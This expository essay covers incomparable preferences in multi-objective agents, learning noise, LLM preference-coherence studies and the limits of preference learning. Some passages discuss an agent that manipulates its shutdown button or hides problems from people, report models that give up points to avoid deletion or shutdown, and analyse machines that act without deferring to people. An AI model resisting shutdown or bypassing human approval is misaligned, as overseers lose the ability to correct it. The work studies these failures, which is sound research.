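The agent compares options by the second number only when they tie on the first. It obeys no matter how many tasks are at stake, and among equally obedient options it does each task as well as it can. This is a lexicographic ordering without a threshold. For any given instruction, the ordering has none of the preferential gaps that Thornley's proposal needs, so a money pump for incomplete preferences can't exploit the agent. Thorstad's objection doesn't apply either, because the agent doesn't have to randomise over how long it runs.

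Strict priorities are difficult to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else and so refuses to fetch coffee by car, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a shutdown instruction is clear enough to avoid most of this difficulty, as long as something else can safely take over, as a pilot does when an autopilot switches off. But the difficulty could return if the agent is unsure whether its shutdown will succeed, because it would then accept any loss on its task for a tiny increase in the chance of obeying.

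A more serious limitation is that the model takes the instruction as given. An agent gets 1 for the first score whether it obeys an instruction to continue or an instruction to shut down. If shutting down means leaving tasks unfinished, an agent that can influence which instruction it receives would do better on the second score by persuading people not to shut it down, or by hiding problems that would make them want to. Thornley's neutrality condition is meant to prevent this kind of interference. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out time, and that an agent might accept a loss now so that it can manipulate the button later. They also leave the problem of building the lexicographic ordering into a real system to future work.

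## Inconsistent choices across similar cases

An agent that always uses the same weights can't lose out through a series of trades, but its choices can still look erratic to its principal. In the numerical example, raising the weight on the first objective from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the agent's choice from B to A. The principal would hardly notice such a change in a specification, but the result is very different, because A scores 4 points more than B on the first objective and 4 points less on the second.

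With a weighted sum, every incomparable pair has a switching point like this. If A scores higher at one permissible weight and B scores higher at another, the two must tie somewhere in between, and the agent's choice changes there. A pair that the principal can rank has no such point inside the permissible range. For example, A scores higher than C at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, so engineers can retune the agent within that range without affecting the choice between them.

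Small errors in the scores have the same effect as small changes in the weight. At a weight of 0.5, an agent that measures A's first score as 7.9 picks B (5.5 against 5.45), and one that measures it as 8.1 picks A (5.55 against 5.5). At that weight, the agent would rank C above A only if it underestimated A's first score by more than a point.

The two liver candidates in the earlier example, one sicker and one nearer, tie when the distance penalty is 0.0125 points per mile. At 0.012 the sicker candidate gets the organ (29.0 against 28.8), and at 0.013 the nearer one does (28.7 against 28.5). An authority could defend either penalty, but patients could reasonably complain if a minor revision changed who received a liver. Setting the penalty permanently would prevent such reversals over time, but two nearly identical pairs of candidates could still get opposite results, with the liver going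 to the sicker candidate in one pair and the nearer candidate in the other.

### Noisy estimates in an agent that learns

So far the agent has known its options' scores, but many agents have to learn them by trial and error, revising their estimates with every new result. In *Q-learning*, a standard method, the agent estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. With several objectives, it keeps one estimate per objective and combines them to choose an action.

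An agent with one objective loses little from a small error, because any action it mistakes for the best must be nearly as good. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues point out in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) that this doesn't hold with several objectives, since two actions can have similar combined scores but very different results. The danger is greatest when an objective has a threshold, because a tiny error can make an action appear to meet a requirement that it fails.

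Space Traders is a small problem used to test this. A ship flies from planet A to planet B and back, and on each leg the agent chooses a direct route, an indirect route or teleportation. The indirect route always succeeds but is slow. The direct route succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and teleportation takes no time but succeeds only 85 per cent of the time. The agent has to complete the round trip as fast as possible while keeping the probability of success at 88 per cent or higher. The best plan is to fly out directly and return indirectly.

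Ding and colleagues trained each version of the agent 20 times, for 20,000 practice trips each time, and recorded which plan it favoured at the end. The table shows results for the standard version, which chooses one leg at a time, and a version that commits to a whole plan before leaving. Each learned either at a constant rate or at a rate that fell gradually to zero.

| Plan (out, back) | Chance of success | Average time | One leg at a time, constant rate | One leg at a time, falling rate | Whole plan, constant rate | Whole plan, falling rate |
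|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, indirect | 90% | 14.5 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 20 |
| Indirect, direct | 90% | 19.9 | 13 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Indirect, indirect | 100% | 22.0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Indirect, teleport | 85% | 12.0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Teleport, indirect | 85% | 8.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The standard agent found the best plan in only 1 of 20 runs, for two reasons. First, it decides locally. When the ship reaches planet B, the agent has not yet received any reward for success, whichever route it took. It therefore applies the 88 per cent requirement to the return leg alone and chooses the direct route, which just meets it. The outward leg must then be completely safe, so the agent takes the slow route there. It misses the plan of taking the risk on the way out and the safe route back, which would save more than five units of time.

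The second reason is noise. Its effect can be seen separately in the version that commits to whole plans, because that agent makes no local decisions. With a constant learning rate, it still ended on the wrong plan in 6 of 20 runs, and 3 of those plans failed the 88 per cent requirement. Each new result moves an estimate by 1 per cent of the difference between the two. By a rough calculation, the estimate for a plan that succeeds 90 per cent of the time then fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, about as large as the plan's 2-point margin over the requirement. In one run, a plan with an 81 per cent chance of success had several lucky trips in a row and twice became the agent's favourite, just before trip 10,000 and again around trip 18,000.

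Letting the learning rate fall to zero removed the variation between runs in both versions. The agent that commits to a whole plan then found the best plan every time, while the agent that chooses one leg at a time settled on the same inferior plan every time. A principal who checks only whether repeated training runs agree would therefore miss the second agent's failure. A falling rate also makes the agent slow to adapt if conditions change.

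Ding and colleagues tried two other remedies, and neither worked in general. Penalizing the agent for failed trips raised its success to 10 of 20 runs, or all 20 with a falling rate, but adding a stop to the direct route brought it back to 0 of 20. A new algorithm that keeps statistics on all trips also succeeded in all 20 runs with a falling rate, but when they changed the travel times so that a different plan was best, it still chose the old plan in all 20. Committing to whole plans works, but the number of plans grows too quickly for this to be practical. Space Traders has nine plans, while a problem with ten situations and three actions in each would have 59,049.

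### When picking at random corrupts earlier choices

An agent that picks at random between equally good options can also misjudge the earlier choices that lead to them. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) call this *value function interference* in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. It occurs when an agent averages results that differ on each objective and then applies a non-linear formula to the average.

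In their example there are three objectives, and an option's overall value is twice its first score minus the product of the other two. The agent first chooses between two paths:

1. The first path leads to a choice between (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1). Each has an overall value of 9, because twice 7 is 14 and the product of the other two scores is 5.
2. The second path leads to an option that scores (8, −3, −3), which has an overall value of 7.
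3. The agent should take the first path. But if it picks at random at the end of that path, the average of what it receives is (7, −3, −3).
4. This average has an overall value of only 5, so the agent concludes that the second path is better.

Nothing in this environment is random except the agent's choices. Vamplew and colleagues trained agents with a range of learning rates and amounts of exploration, 100 times for each combination. Over large parts of that range, agents that broke ties at random usually settled on the worse path. Always choosing the first tied option in the list reduced the share of trials with this mistake by almost 30 percentage points. Always choosing the last helped nearly as much, so the gain came mostly from breaking ties consistently. Lowering the first score of one of the tied options by 0.0001 let almost every agent find the best result.

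The error can also make a path look too good. Suppose an agent values options by the lower of two scores, the rule that selects the balanced option D in the numerical example. If it picks at random between (8, 4) and (4, 8), each worth 4, it records an average of (6, 6), worth 6. It will then turn down D, which scores (5.5, 5) and is worth 5, to reach options worth 4. This is a mistake if the principal cares about each result separately, but not if the principal cares only about averages over many repetitions.

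Agents that use a weighted sum don't have this problem, since the average of two tied options has the same weighted sum as each option. They are also unaffected if learning inflates every estimate by the same amount, which Q-learning often does to a lesser degree. Vamplew and colleagues simulated 1,000 choices between ten Pareto-optimal plans for a submarine that collects treasure. Equal inflation never changed the choices of an agent with a weighted sum, but an agent with a threshold made many errors after even slight inflation and chose wrongly nearly every time when inflation was large. In one case, inflation moved a plan that narrowly missed the threshold from eighth place to first.

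Thresholds and other non-linear formulas can express priorities that a weighted sum can't, but they make a learning agent less stable. Both papers date from early 2024, though Vamplew and colleagues have since revised theirs. Both use problems small enough for the agent to store every estimate in a table. The researchers expect these faults to be worse in larger systems that approximate their estimates with neural networks, but these experiments don't test that. The faults don't apply to a driving planner that scores each trajectory with a fixed formula.

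### Ladders of improving options

Language models have no table of estimates for researchers to inspect, so studies of their consistency have to examine their choices. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of statements about the world. They reported that the answers fitted a utility function, and that larger and more capable models had more coherent preferences.

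Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, asked whether a model keeps such preferences when the state of the world it prefers gets better in the relevant respect, as it should. They turned statements from the earlier study into *ladders* of seven versions each, ordered from worst to best, with the original in the middle. A ladder might run from having a poor generator to having an excellent one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the variations, and people flagged 35 ladders for revision. The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to check that each ladder was in the right order and that only the intended property changed. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

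Each model then chose between versions from the same ladder. It also chose between each version and each of 30 fixed statements on other subjects, 20 times per pair, with the order of the options reversed in half of the trials. For each ladder and fixed statement, this gives a seven-point curve showing how often the model chose each version over the statement, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. A consistent model's curve should never fall as the version improves.

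On the first task, the models chose the better version about 97 per cent of the time on average. On the second, an average of only 59.5 per cent of the curves never fell, or 62.8 per cent without a version of GLM-4.5 that had been trained only to predict text. The table also gives the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend.

| Model | Never fell, reasoning off | Never fell, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
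|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – | 81.5% | – |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8% | – | 84.0% |
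| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – | 83.6% | – |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | – | 87.4% | – |

Larger models were not reliably more consistent. GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much less capable model, was slightly more consistent than either version of the full GPT-5.4. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more consistent, but they did not test this.

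Reasoning before answering made all three sizes of GPT-5.4 more consistent, by 17 to 33 percentage points. The gains for Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron were small, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid became almost 9 points less consistent. The claim that reasoning makes preferences more coherent therefore depends heavily on one family of models.

Three further measures test whether the requirement that a curve never falls is too strict:

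- *Isotonic fit.* This measures how closely a curve resembles the nearest curve that never changes direction. The average was 0.932 out of 1, so most curves contained only local reversals. The measure allows either direction, so a steadily falling curve would also score well.
- *The Jonckheere–Terpstra test.* This looks for an upward trend across the trials. It found one in 77.2 per cent of the curves.
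- *Prediction.* The researchers fitted a statistical model to 80 per cent of the pairs and used it to predict choices on the rest. Its predictions scored 0.918 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.664 when they shuffled the positions on the ladder.

The models thus responded to the improvements but still made reversals. The main measure can also overstate consistency, because a completely flat curve never falls. A model that always chose the fixed statement would score 100 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the largest share of curves that never fell but the smallest share with an upward trend. Together, these shares imply that at least 22 per cent of its curves never fell and showed no significant rise. A flat curve may be reasonable if the fixed statement is far better or far worse than every version, but it is weak evidence that a model has finely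 ordered preferences.

Reasoning reduced the share of curves with an upward trend in all six models tested both with and without it. Some of the apparent gain in consistency from reasoning could therefore come from models responding to the improvements less often.

Consistency also varied by subject. Without reasoning, an average of 68 per cent of curves for statements about life and species never fell, compared with 40 per cent for religion and 38 per cent for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training data. This is plausible, but life and species has only four ladders, religion one and personal freedom three, so the differences may reflect a few particular statements.

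### What a reversal shows

A falling curve could reflect contradictory preferences, which is the most obvious interpretation, or incomparable options. The model chooses the fourth version over a fixed statement, the fixed statement over the fifth version, and the fifth version over the fourth. If each choice expresses a preference, the model's preferences are circular. But an agent that finds both versions incomparable with the fixed statement could make the same choices without contradictory preferences, by picking arbitrarily whenever the fixed statement is an option.

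In the numerical example, an option scoring (*x*, 3) is incomparable with B when *x* is between about 6.7 and 10. Suppose a ladder has seven options with *x* equal to 4.4, 5.6, 6.8, 8, 9.2, 10.4 and 11.6. The agent prefers B to the first two, finds the middle three incomparable with B, and prefers the last two to B. If it picks at random whenever it has no preference, its true curve is 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, which never falls.

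A researcher who ran 20 independent trials on each pair would probably see a fall anyway. The three middle options might win 11, 8 and 10 times, for example. The chance that three such counts come out in non-decreasing order is

1/6 + *p*₂/2 + *p*₃/3,

where *p*₂ is the chance that two counts are equal and *p*₃ is the chance that all three are. With 20 trials, *p*₂ is about 0.125 and *p*₃ about 0.018, which gives 23.5 per cent. So this agent would fail the test about three times in four even though improving an option never makes it less likely to pick that option. More trials would make things worse, because exact ties between counts become rarer and the chance of passing falls towards one in six.

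This calculation doesn't explain the results that Ajayi and colleagues obtained, because they set the models' temperature to 0. *Temperature* controls how randomly a language model selects each word, and at 0 it always selects the most likely one. Ten repetitions of the same prompt are then close to ten copies of one answer. The researchers report that the models chose decisively, with rates near 0 or 1. The reversals they found must therefore come mostly from a model consistently choosing one version and consistently rejecting a better one, rather than from chance. The trend test also overstates the evidence, because it counts near-copies as independent trials.

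But decisive answers don't rule out incomparability. An agent without a preference can pick by some irrelevant feature, such as a phrase in one version, and it will then pick the same way every time it sees that wording. If this made each of the three middle options equally likely to win all its trials or lose them all, four of the eight possible patterns would never go from a win to a loss, so the agent would pass half the time. The observed average is close to this, so it can't by itself distinguish arbitrary picking from incoherence. Arbitrary picking is only a possible explanation, though, because nobody knows how many versions, if any, the models found incomparable with the fixed statements.

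A better experiment would vary the wording of each pair many times and add a third answer, that neither option is better. The explanations then make different predictions:

| Explanation | How often the model chooses the ladder option as it improves | Use of the third answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete preferences with some noise | rises at each step near the switching point | rare, and only near that point |
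| Incomparable options | stays level over several steps and then rises | common over the same steps |
| Incoherent preferences | falls at some step, and falls there again with fresh wordings | no stable pattern |

The experiment would also have to confirm that the model prefers the better version when it compares any two versions from the same ladder directly. Otherwise a level stretch might only mean that the model can't tell the versions apart. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that some neighbouring versions may be indistinguishable to a model. They also checked whether each step changed only the intended property. Just 9 of the 146 ladders passed outright, and they kept the 115 with inconclusive results unless another check ruled them out.

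Such a test would need nearly 400 independent wordings for each version to detect a rise from 50 to 60 per cent with conventional levels of confidence. It must also allow the third answer, because an agent without a preference, if forced to choose, could pick by a rule that disfavours better versions and so look incoherent.

### Trading points against shutdown

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, varied one side of a trade-off in smaller steps. They told eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to maximise their points in a game by choosing 1, 2 or 3, each worth that many points. In five scenarios, choosing 3 also had an unwelcome consequence for the model, which was shutdown, deletion, more human oversight, restricted capabilities or less computing power. The severity ranged from 0 to 10. In a sixth scenario, choosing 2 gave the model free time. Each model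 was tested on all six scenarios, with 50 trials at each level of severity.

The researchers sorted the 48 combinations of model and scenario by how the choices changed with severity. One showed a gradual shift away from the extra points, and four showed a sharp switch. The researchers counted only these five, about 10 per cent, as meaningfully coherent. Another 17 showed what they called a weak trade-off, and 26 showed no trade-off.

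These categories measure more than coherence. A model that always chooses 3 shows no trade-off, but its choices are completely consistent. It may have no aversion to the threat, or it may be following the instruction to maximise points. Claude Opus 4.1 didn't trade points against computing power or shutdown but avoided any risk of deletion, which is an unusual set of priorities but not a contradictory one.

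The "weak" category has the same difficulty as the ladder experiment, since the two coherent categories require that the curve never change direction across 11 levels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed one of the largest effects in the study, going from never to always choosing the points, or the reverse, as the severity of capability restrictions varied. Mikaelson and colleagues still classified this as weak because the change wasn't steady. An agent that picked at random over a few middle levels would probably be classified as weak too.

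The study shows that a model's behaviour in one scenario poorly predicts its behaviour in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up points to avoid deletion only when the severity was 5 or more, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 did so at any severity above 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to severity in all six scenarios and the older Gemini 1.5 Pro in none. To test whether models avoided shutdown only to earn points later, Mikaelson and colleagues also told them that they were playing the final round. The results didn't fit that explanation.

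### When the stated preferences leave a pair open

In the two previous studies, the researchers had to infer the models' preferences from their choices. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) instead gave models somebody else's preferences and asked what followed from them. The researchers therefore knew the correct answer to each question, even when the answer was that nothing followed.

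One test gave models up to 150 of a person's comparisons between 100 items and asked whether the person preferred one item to another. If a chain of comparisons connects the two items, the answer follows by transitivity. If none does, the pair is incomparable on the information given. When no chain existed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to give a definite answer or reject the question as badly specified. Some answers relied on crude substitutes for a chain, such as counting how many comparisons each item had won. GPT-5.2 and the open model gpt-oss-120b instead stopped searching too early and declared pairs incomparable when a chain did connect them.

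A second test gave the models a person's ranking of single items and had them compare two bundles. Neither bundle was better item by item, so the ranking didn't determine which one the person would prefer. All four models nearly always chose the bundle with the single best item, even when it held only that item and the other bundle held 20. They seldom mentioned that they were assuming the person would prefer it. The results barely changed when answers that mentioned the assumption counted as correct.

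The models' choices here may be quite consistent, since they all follow the same rule. The problem is that the rule is not the principal's. Such a model would score well on a consistency test, as would the Space Traders agent that settled on the same inferior plan in every run.

Changing the question format helped only partly. Adding a "not enough information" choice improved Gemini's answers about incomparable pairs, but led Claude to select it even when the answer was determined. Something similar happened when the researchers asked models to match two groups of people under strict conditions that were sometimes impossible to satisfy. Models that could report that no solution existed recognised more of the impossible cases, but also reported this more often when there was a solution. Adding a third answer to the ladder experiment would require a similar check on pairs whose right answer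 is already known.

Writing code did not solve the problem either. An agent that knows the permissible weights can find incomparable pairs with a short calculation, but it has to write the correct one. When Hosseini and colleagues let models write and run programs, the programs eliminated the errors that came from long lists, but the answers on incomparable bundles were always wrong because the models had written their assumption into the code. In these tests, the models had seen only some of the person's preferences, and the person might have had a definite preference between the bundles. The results therefore show whether a model recognises missing information, and only indirectly whether it would recognise a hard choice. Hosseini and colleagues cite more direct evidence from work by John Dickerson and others on kidney allocation, in which models failed to reproduce the indecision that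 people express about hard moral choices.

A model's account of its own aims is also an unreliable guide to its choices. Hosseini and colleagues asked models which of several possible matchings they preferred, then used other language models to judge from the written reasoning which standard each model was trying to meet. The chosen matching often failed the standard the model seemed to be aiming for, particularly when the preferences contained ties or gaps. The judges may have misread some of the reasoning, but the ladder experiment found a similar mismatch without using judges. Models that ranked the versions of a statement almost perfectly against each other often failed to follow that ranking when they compared the same versions with something else. Developers who use a model's ranking of its options to predict its other choices will therefore often be wrong.

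## What forced choices hide from an agent that learns from people

Few principals have stated which weights they consider permissible, so developers usually infer what people want from their choices between two options. People generally have to choose one even if they prefer neither, so the agent may learn a preference that nobody has.

### How a reward model learns from choices

To train a language model this way, developers have it write two answers to the same request and ask a person, the *annotator*, which is better. They use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives each answer a score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

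Choices and numbers are usually linked by the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards of A and B, the probability that a person chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

The probability that an annotator chooses A over B is a logistic function of the difference in rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A's reward is 1 point higher and to 88 per cent if it is 2 points higher. Training fits the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. If annotators chose A over B 73 per cent of the time and there were no other data, A's fitted reward would be about 1 point higher than B's.

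The model therefore treats how often people choose one option over another as a measure of how much better it is. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, trace this to the completeness axiom. In their account, the method assumes that people compare everything on a single scale of utility and that any inconsistency in their answers is noise.

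### What an even split can mean

Suppose annotators compare A and B from the numerical example, and half choose each. The Bradley–Terry model gives A and B equal rewards, but at least three different situations could produce this split:

| Situation | Choose A over B | Choose A+ over B | Same person asked about A and B again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the weight 0.5 and is indifferent | 50% | 100% | often changes her answer |
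| Everyone finds A and B incomparable and tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | often changes her answer |
| Half use the weight 0.4 and half use 0.6 | 50% | 50% | repeats her answer |

Replacing A with A+, a slightly better version of A, reveals whether people were indifferent between A and B. If they were, they all choose A+, but their choices stay evenly split if they find the options incomparable or disagree about the weights. To tell incomparability from disagreement, a researcher has to ask the same person about A and B more than once. Annotators with firm weights repeat their answers, and annotators who choose at random change theirs about half the time. An annotator who settles hard choices by habit, such as always taking the first option, would seem to have a firm preference until the researcher reversed the order.

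The researcher also has to check that annotators choose A+ over A. Benavoli and colleagues describe people who can't tell apart two options with close utilities. If half a point is too small for them to notice, they may not switch to A+ even if A and B are exactly tied.

Adding the comparisons with A+ to the training data isn't enough to solve the problem, because a single reward can't fit them all. Suppose annotators split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B, but choose A+ over A 95 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit puts B's reward midway between the other two. The model then predicts that people choose B over A and A+ over B 66 per cent of the time each, and A+ over A only 79 per cent of the time. These predictions include two moderate preferences that the annotators don't have and understate the one that they do.

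Disagreement can also produce choices that no reward function fits. Suppose three annotators rank the same three answers, from best to worst, as XYZ, YZX and ZXY. A majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split for each pair, though the annotators split two to one on every pair. *REBEL* (2024) notes that such cycles can come from pooling different groups of people or from people judging different pairs by different features, and that they become much more likely as the number of possible answers grows. It recommends replacing the reward model in these settings with a *preference model*, which predicts the choice between two answers directly. A preference model doesn't need a consistent ranking, but if it predicts 50 per cent for A and B, it still doesn't show why people split.

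Wang makes a similar point about an AI system's own probabilities. Researchers sometimes measure how evenly a model spreads its probability over the available actions and treat an even spread as a sign of confusion. Wang objects that the measure can't identify hard choices, because a tie or a lack of information would also make the probabilities even.

### The unreliability problem

Wang's *unreliability problem* is that methods which align AI systems with people's preferences are reliable only if people always have a preference. The name refers to the methods, so an agent can have this problem even if it behaves perfectly consistently. If a traveller chooses Lisbon over Barcelona, Wang sees at least three possibilities:

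- She prefers Lisbon.
- She finds the two cities incomparable and picked Lisbon arbitrarily.
- She found the choice hard at first, but came to prefer Lisbon by deliberating.

An AI system that observes only her choice can't tell which is true. Wang concludes that the system can't reliably learn her values from her behaviour.

This is right about a single choice, but further choices would help. Suppose a flight to Barcelona becomes slightly cheaper. If the traveller picked Lisbon by tossing a coin, she may well choose Barcelona next time. If she preferred Lisbon by more than the saving, she will choose it again, whether she had that preference from the start or formed it by deliberating. Follow-up questions can therefore expose some arbitrary choices, but they don't reveal how a preference arose.

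Whether that matters depends on what the system does with the answer. A travel agent booking this trip only needs to know that she now prefers Lisbon. But a system that predicts her next holiday, or somebody else's, could predict wrongly if it inferred that she generally cares more about money than architecture. She may have decided to spend less this year, and could just as reasonably have decided not to.

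Wang also holds that behaviour alone can't separate incomparability from equality or uncertainty. This seems too strong for equality, since the small improvement test predicts different choices for equal and incomparable options. The claim is more convincing for uncertainty. A traveller might think that one city is better for her but have no idea which one. She might also ignore a small discount, and her choices would then look the same as those of someone who finds the cities incomparable.

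### When an arbitrary choice looks like a mistake

Benavoli and colleagues, who also propose giving shutdown instructions strict priority over tasks, show how forced choices could affect an agent's willingness to ask for permission. They use an *assistance game*, a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced, in which a machine tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing what it is. The game runs as follows:

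1. The person has a utility function that the machine can't see.
2. The machine observes a set of her choices and estimates her utility from them.
3. It finds a new option that might improve on the status quo. It can carry out the new option at once, do nothing, or defer to her.
4. If it defers, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off, which preserves the status quo.

In this model, a person is *rational* if she always chooses the option with the higher utility, and *boundedly rational* if limits on her time or attention sometimes make her choose the other one. Benavoli and colleagues represent bounded rationality by adding random noise to her utilities.

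Suppose the machine is certain that its proposal is worth 6 to a person and the status quo is worth 5. If she is rational, deferring to her also yields 6, so the machine loses nothing by asking. If she makes a mistake one time in ten, deferring yields 5.9 on average, and the machine does better by going ahead without asking.

A machine that is uncertain of the person's utility can do better by deferring to her. If the proposal is equally likely to be worth 8 or 3, going ahead yields 5.5 on average. Deferring to a rational person yields 6.5, because she stops the bad proposal and allows the good one. The machine should still defer to a person who makes mistakes less than 40 per cent of the time. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that a machine that is certain of her utility never does best by deferring to a boundedly rational person, but an uncertain machine may.

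They then consider a rational person with two utility functions who has to choose between incomparable options. They assume that she settles each choice by drawing a weight at random from a distribution around some average, and that she draws a new weight every time. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be how much better the first option is on each utility, *t* the average weight on the first utility, and *τ* the standard deviation of the weights. If *τ* is small, she chooses the first option with a probability of about

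Φ( (*t* *d*₁ + (1 − *t*) *d*₂) / (*τ* |*d*₁ − *d*₂|) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The numerator is the difference between the options at her average weight, and the denominator measures how much that difference varies from one choice to the next.

We can apply this to the numerical example with an average weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which puts about 95 per cent of her weights between 0.4 and 0.6:

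| Pair | Difference at the average weight | Chance that she chooses the first |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 0.25 | nearly 100% |
| A+ or B | 0.25 | 72% |
| A or B | 0 | 50% |
| A or C | 0.5 | nearly 100% |

A+ is 0.25 points better than both A and B at her average weight, but she chooses it over A far more consistently than over B. A model with a single level of noise for every pair, such as Bradley–Terry, can't reproduce this difference. A machine that assumes she has complete preferences will conclude that she makes mistakes, mostly when her objectives conflict.

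Now suppose B is the status quo and the machine proposes A+. If it is certain that she values options at her average weight, it calculates an expected value of 5.75 for going ahead and 5.68 for deferring, because she would refuse A+ 28 per cent of the time. It therefore goes ahead without asking, treating each refusal as an error even though she could reasonably have chosen either option.

### How far the forced-choice result reaches

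The claim that the machine never defers holds only if it has no uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues think the result also applies to machines that act as if they were certain, such as a neural network that outputs a single estimate of each utility. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, such a machine never deferred, while three machines that represented their uncertainty sometimes did. Each simulated person had one utility function, so the simulations test the effects of noise and certainty but not of incomparable options. Certainty may be the greater danger, because the model also implies that a machine with no uncertainty won't defer even to a rational person if asking carries a penalty.

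The result also depends on how the person picks. Benavoli and colleagues say other mechanisms can also make a rational person look boundedly rational, but a perfectly regular habit would not. If she settled every hard choice by one fixed weight, the machine would detect no errors in her choices and would have no reason to override her. It would instead mistake her habit for a preference, as in the problem Wang describes, but without noise in her choices.

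Their remedy is to let people report that two options are incomparable and to have the machine keep the utilities separate. They prove that deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, whether or not the machine is certain. This doesn't ensure that the machine will defer. Suppose the status quo is B and the proposal is A+. Deferring leads to B, because in their model the person keeps the status quo unless the proposal is better, and going ahead leads to A+. Neither dominates the other, so the machine has no decisive reason to choose either. Benavoli and colleagues say that the machine takes no action when its options are incomparable, but a designer would have to build that in or, preferably, add a rule that the machine defers whenever deferring isn't dominated.

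They also conclude that forcing people to choose makes current alignment procedures flawed from the start. Forced answers do lose information, so their argument against the data is strong. Their argument about supervision is more limited, because it applies to a machine that calculates whether to defer, and they haven't shown that language models trained on forced choices decide this way.

### What questions about single cases leave out

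Forced choices can also hide definite preferences. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study people who help design a decision rule, such as one for allocating kidneys, by saying what it should do in individual cases. They assume that each person has several *priorities*, each of which ranks whole rules, and call this *internal pluralism*. They identify two ways that forced choices about single cases can misrepresent such a person.

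The first concerns priorities that depend on the overall pattern of decisions. In one of their examples, a rule has to allocate two goods between two people, one of whom is a relative of the person answering. She gives 90 per cent of the weight to equality and 10 per cent to helping her family. When somebody asks her only about the first good, equality favours whichever person won't get the second, but she isn't told who that is. Flanigan and Si assume that she considers both possibilities, so equality gives her no overall reason to prefer either person. She therefore follows her small preference for family and chooses the relative, and she does the same when asked about the second good.

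A standard learner will conclude that she cares only about family, so it will give both goods to the relative. By her priorities, that rule scores 0.10, while giving one good to each person scores 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of questions of this kind can reveal how much weight she gives to a priority that cancels out completely. A priority that cancels only partly can mislead the learner. For example, someone who wants one recipient to get slightly more than half of the goods may seem to want that recipient to get everything.

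This failure can happen without incomparable options, because she may be able to rank all the possible rules. The solution is to ask about the priorities themselves or about whole rules, like the policies in the liver study.

The second failure occurs when priorities conflict within a single case. Flanigan and Si add up the weighted evidence for each option separately. A person has a preference only if the difference between the two totals is a large enough share of their sum. If there is little evidence on either side, she is *indifferent*, as she might be about whether a trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If there is plenty of evidence but neither side is far enough ahead, she is *conflicted*, as she might be if the trolley threatened either her mother or 1,000 strangers.

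In the numerical example, with a weight of 0.5 on each objective, the evidence is 2.25 for A+ and 2 for B, a difference of about 6 per cent of the total. The evidence is 1 for A and 0.5 for C, a difference of 33 per cent. If a preference requires a difference of at least 20 per cent, she is conflicted about A+ and B and prefers A to C. With two equally weighted objectives, this threshold gives the same preferences as permissible weights from 0.4 to 0.6, so conflict in this model corresponds closely to incomparability.

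### Letting people report that they cannot decide

Flanigan and Si used simulations to measure what forced answers cost. In each case, the rule had to choose one of five candidates, and each candidate had scores on five features. The learner tried to discover how much weight a simulated person gave to each feature, and it chose its questions to be as informative as possible. Simulated people who were indifferent or conflicted still had to answer, and they did so in one of three ways:

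| How undecided people answered | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is a share of the typical difference between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss is a share of the largest possible difference. The learned rules did well in most cases but could do badly in a few. The estimated weights were off by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error, which matters if officials publish them as a statement of what people value.

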